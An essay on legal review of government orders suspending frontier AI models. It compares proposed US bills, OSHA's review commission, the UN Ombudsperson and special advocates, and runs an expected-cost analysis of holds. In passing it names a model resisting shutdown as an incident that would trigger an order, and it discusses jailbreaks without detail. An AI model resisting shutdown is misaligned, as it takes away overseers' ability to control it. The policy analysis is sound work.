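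*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would give a reviewer little help in deciding whether a risk is imminent. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk" but does not specify how likely or how soon the catastrophe must be. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk. A future Commerce Secretary might still send an is-informed letter citing a different reason, such as use by foreign military intelligence, which was one of the grounds for the June letter.

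The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives companies less protection. If the Homeland Security Secretary decided that a serious incident had occurred, he or she could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill requires a report to Congress on the reasons for the order, but it does not require the Secretary to give the company those reasons. It also sets no expiry date for orders.

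Its triggers are narrower than the FRONTIER Act's because they require an incident to have already happened, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing ten deaths. Incidents during structured testing do not count, so a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found while testing Fable 5 would probably not qualify, even if it revealed a serious danger.

The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before its release, with one possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

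| Proposal | How a developer could contest a decision | If officials do not act in time | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasser's plan | Court review, with the burden on the government | The order lapses | Not a bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Expedited hearing, then federal courts in Washington | A provisional order lapses after about 45 days | Introduced 23 July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Petition to the Secretary; federal appeals court | The petition counts as refused | Introduced 23 July, in committee |
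| American AI Security Act | No appeal in MeriTalk's account | The developer may release the model | Introduced 10 November, in committee |

These deadlines might not have shortened the suspension of Fable 5, which ended on 30 June. A provisional order issued under the FRONTIER Act on 12 June could have lasted until about 27 July, and Rasser's 30-day deadline would have fallen in mid-July. Anthropic would have gained written findings and, if officials had accepted that a patch was enough, a lighter remedy.

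Rep. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wants his AI kill switch bill passed before this Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form their work on AI will take. The scope and timing of any law are also uncertain because the president is from the other party, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

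### Separating the judge from the inspector

Congress faced a similar question about workplace safety in 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects employers and can order them to fix hazards and pay penalties. Business groups did not want the same department to write the rules, enforce them and judge disputes, so Congress created a separate court-like body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission.

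An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. A Review Commission judge then holds a hearing, where the Labor Department must prove the violation. The Commission's three members can review the judge's decision, and the losing side can go to a federal appeals court. An employer who contests the citation in good faith normally does not have to fix the alleged hazard until the case ends.

Some hazards require action sooner than that, and for those the Labor Department must ask an ordinary federal court for an order. If a trench is about to collapse, an OSHA inspector can urge the employer to get the workers out, but only a judge can order it. The judge can issue an order without hearing from the employer, but such an order lasts no more than five days. An AI law could similarly let a judge stop a model for a few days on the government's evidence alone, then require a hearing with both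 sides.

In *Law at the speed of innovation*, Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggests that the Review Commission could offer lessons for AI governance, but she thinks AI may be too broad a subject for a tribunal tied to one agency. Her alternatives include a specialised tribunal that hears private disputes when both sides agree, and one that gives ordinary courts non-binding answers to technical questions.

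A separate commission would solve the most obvious problem with US export licensing, where the Under Secretary hears appeals against his own bureau. The OSHA model offers little help with secret evidence, since OSHA's cases rarely involve any. A commission would also depend on politicians to appoint its members. The Review Commission lost its quorum in April 2023 and had no members at all by May 2025, so employers who appealed to it could not get a decision. If an AI tribunal lost its quorum, emergency orders would stay in force unless the law made them lapse.

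### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

In October 2001 the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to Al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets, as the Council required, and neither body told him its evidence. In September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been unable to answer the evidence and no court could review it. The judges left the freeze in force for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU then sent Kadi a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen, and he sued again.

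The ruling threatened the whole sanctions system, since European governments might have to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own courts. In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests from people who wanted to come off the list. The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments and two months in dialogue with the applicant, and can extend the first period to six months and the second to four. The Ombudsperson considers whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing today, which makes this closer to a merits review than a legality review.

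The Ombudsperson then makes a recommendation to the Security Council's sanctions committee. Under a rule in force since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the list after 60 days unless all fifteen committee members agree to keep it or one of them takes the case to the full Council. By the early 2020s the office had completed almost 90 cases, and about 70 percent ended in removal. The committee had apparently never overturned a recommendation to remove someone. The 70 percent figure is not an error rate for the list, because people with a strong case are more likely to apply and some applicants had cut their ties with Al-Qaida since being listed.

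The Ombudsperson cannot force a government to hand over intelligence. About twenty governments have agreed to share confidential material, but the applicant does not see it. Sanctions stay in force during the review. The post was empty for almost a year from August 2017. The UN took Kadi off its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him, after the Ombudsperson had examined his case.

The EU's highest court gave its final ruling in Yassin Kadi's case in July 2013. It held that judges must check whether at least one of the reasons for a sanctions listing is detailed enough and supported by evidence. An authority can ask to keep that evidence from the person concerned, but if it also withholds the evidence from the judges, they must decide without it. Authorities therefore have a strong reason to show the court their files.

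An AI review body could combine the two approaches. A national law could require officials to give an ombudsperson the whole file, something the Security Council has not required of governments. But the UN timetable of six to ten months is too slow for a commercial model, because a successor may replace it within that time. The ombudsperson would have to give a first opinion within days, which is feasible only for a specific claim about a model that government testers already know.

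### Advocates who can see the evidence

A judge who reads a secret file alone hears only one side of the case. Britain has tried to correct this since 1997 with special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who represent a person's interests in closed hearings that the person's own lawyers cannot attend. The special advocate can challenge the secrecy of each document, question the government's witnesses and point out weaknesses in the evidence.

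In 2006 a special advocate happened to be working on two men's cases and noticed that the government had accused both of using the same false passport. Neither man could have found the contradiction himself, and two judges hearing one case each might have missed it.

The main weakness of special advocates is that they usually cannot discuss the case with the person they represent after reading the secret evidence. An innocent explanation may be obvious only to that person. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. Two years later it did not require as much disclosure for a Home Office employee who had lost his security clearance and was suing for discrimination. An AI company's challenge to a commercial restriction would probably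 be closer to the second case.

In 2011 a US federal appeals court found that the Treasury had violated an Islamic charity's rights by using classified evidence without trying to give the charity an unclassified summary or let a lawyer with clearance see the material. The charity still lost, because the court thought those steps would not have changed the outcome.

If a government suspends a model over a secret report of a jailbreak, the developer could give the advocate questions before she reads the report. It could ask which software flaws the model found, whether anyone had already published them, and whether other models can find them too. Anthropic disputed the danger on these points in June. The advocate would need a technical expert with security clearance to judge the answers, and the government would have to fund both of them without choosing either.

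### What to allow while the case continues

A reviewer has to decide how far to restrict a suspended model until the final ruling. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the model is dangerous, in which case a full release would do $2 billion of harm in that time. If the model is harmless, keeping it suspended would cost the developer and its customers $50 million. Releasing it only to vetted users would cut the harm to $200 million and the cost of the restriction to $10 million.

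- Full hold: 0.95 × $50 million = $47.5 million
- Full release: 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million
- Vetted users only: 0.05 × $200 million + 0.95 × $10 million = $19.5 million

The third option has by far the lowest expected cost. The Commerce Secretary eventually chose something like it for Mythos 5.

Some American judges reason in a similar way. In 1986 Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, proposed that a court should grant a temporary order if P × C is greater than (1 − P) × D, where P is the chance that the applicant will win the case, C is the harm to the applicant if the court refuses the order, and D is the harm to the other side if the court grants it. The developer's request for a full release would fail, because 0.95 × $50 million is less than 0.05 × $2 billion. But Posner's formula compares only two outcomes, so a court that applied it mechanically could overlook vetted access.

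The best choice depends heavily on how likely the danger is.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Full hold | Full release | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $49.75 million | $10 million | $10.95 million |
| 5% | $47.5 million | $100 million | $19.5 million |
| 20% | $40 million | $400 million | $48 million |

With these figures, full release has the lowest expected loss when the chance of danger is below about 0.55 percent, vetted access when it is between about 0.55 and 16.7 percent, and a full hold when it is higher. A reviewer who has read the secret file therefore needs only a good idea of which range the probability falls in. If officials claim 15 percent and the developer claims 1 percent, vetted access is the best option on either estimate.

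The quality of the vetting also matters. If the chance of danger is 5 percent, vetted access is better than a full hold only if vetting cuts the harm below $760 million. If an approved user might pass dangerous abilities to an attacker, the reviewer may have to keep the full hold in place.

The calculation also affects what the government should have to prove. If it had to show that the model was probably dangerous, it would lose when the chance of danger was 20 percent, even though a full hold has the lowest expected loss at that level. A better rule would require the government to prove the facts behind its estimate, such as that the jailbreak works, and to show why a lighter measure would not be enough.

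The $50 million may also leave out some of the harm caused by a hold. Krikorian reports that Firefox's developers, who had early access to an earlier Mythos model, fixed 271 bugs it had found in a single release. If a hold delays such repairs, some software stays vulnerable for longer, whether or not the model is dangerous.

The cost of a hold also grows with time. If a ten-day hold costs $50 million, a ninety-day hold would cost $450 million. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the full hold would have an expected cost of $427.5 million and be the worst of the three options, assuming the danger from release had not also grown. This is a good reason for emergency orders to expire unless officials justify them again.

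### When the harm could be catastrophic

If the possible harm is $200 billion instead of $2 billion, and vetting still removes 90 percent of it, a full hold is cheapest whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.2 percent. No reviewer could reliably distinguish 0.1 percent from 0.3 percent for a new kind of jailbreak, so the result would depend on a guess.

The method becomes much less useful when the possible harm is human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives counts as $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules, the harm is $80 quadrillion. It would then be worth spending $50 million to avoid a chance of extinction of less than one in a billion. Officials could claim at least that much risk for almost any advanced model.

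A review body could reduce this problem by asking for evidence of a particular route to disaster before weighing any numbers. Officials might have to show that the model can do something dangerous that other available systems cannot, and that its safeguards no longer prevent it. This test would exclude the weather model. It might also exclude a real danger that nobody could yet describe, so people who expect catastrophe from advanced AI would object to it.

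The reviewer should also consider whether a decision to lift the restriction could be reversed. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, so a mistaken release would be brief, although an attack during those hours could still do permanent harm. Nobody can undo a release of weights or a training run, so in those cases the reviewer has a stronger reason to keep the hold in place and a corresponding duty to decide quickly.

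### Delay and leaks

Officials may fear that a hearing would give an attacker time to act. That is a strong reason not to require a hearing before an urgent order, but it is a weak argument against reviewing the order afterwards. The AI Kill Switch Act keeps an order in force while the company's petition is pending, and Anthropic's framework would allow provisional measures before a court ruled. The attacker would gain time only if the reviewer wrongly suspended the order.

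Review within days may still be too fast to be accurate, since developers test their own models for months. Rasser replies that the agency would be checking one claim against results it already had from pre-release testing. He notes that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has completed more than 40 evaluations and has agreements with five leading developers. His reply is convincing for a jailbreak that testers can repeat, but less so for a spy's warning that a foreign group has misused the model, because the test results would not help a reviewer decide whether to believe the spy.

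Secret evidence is also more likely to leak as more people see it. The risk is greatest for a source's identity, which a reviewer may not need. If an informant describes a jailbreak and government testers reproduce it, the reviewer can examine the test results without learning who reported it. When the informant's word is the only evidence, at least one independent person has to assess the informant's reliability, and the government has to accept some risk of a leak.

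Written reasons are also risky, because a detailed public account of a jailbreak would help people use it. Rasser proposes that the agency issue both unclassified and classified findings. The public version could leave out the prompts but state what kind of ability caused concern, whether testers had reproduced the problem, and why a patch was not enough. Officials would still have to give the prompts to the developer privately, because it would need them to repair its model.

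### Large firms and inexpert judges

A new agency might come to serve the companies it supervises. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have over $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Exempting start-ups weakens the accusation, but a growing rival would face the new costs just as it began to compete with the leaders.

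Evaluators can be captured too. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for fees will compete to be the least troublesome. Rasser would fund the agency publicly, limit conflicts of interest and give its leaders fixed, staggered terms. Fixed terms may protect them less than he hopes, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump dismiss members of several independent bodies while they challenged their removal.

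Rasser also argues that any risk of capture would be smaller than it is now, when a chief executive's call to a cabinet member can lead to a shutdown. He is probably right about secret influence over a single case. But a company that helped shape a permanent agency's rules could gain an advantage in every case, and public hearings would not necessarily reveal that advantage.

The review procedures could favour large firms. A company with its own Washington lawyers can prepare a petition in 48 hours, but a small one may spend that time looking for a lawyer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that receives the order can appeal, so a business like Legion LegalTech, which depended on Anthropic's models, would have to rely on its supplier to do so. An ombudsperson could accept complaints from customers and researchers without giving each of them a full hearing, and look for problems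 that the largest companies had no reason to mention.

Judges' lack of technical knowledge is a problem, but officials have it too. Rasser puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Bullock argues that the government cannot build the expertise it needs in a few months, so it should start building it before an emergency. Judges can decide some important questions without understanding how a model works, such as whether anyone reproduced the jailbreak, whether officials tried it on competing models, and whether officials considered a less restrictive order.

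A tribunal would need its own experts for the remaining technical questions. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies concerned or have recently left them. A long cooling-off period would exclude those with a conflict of interest, but also much of the current knowledge. University researchers could fill some of the gap if the government gave them security clearance and access to the models before a dispute began.
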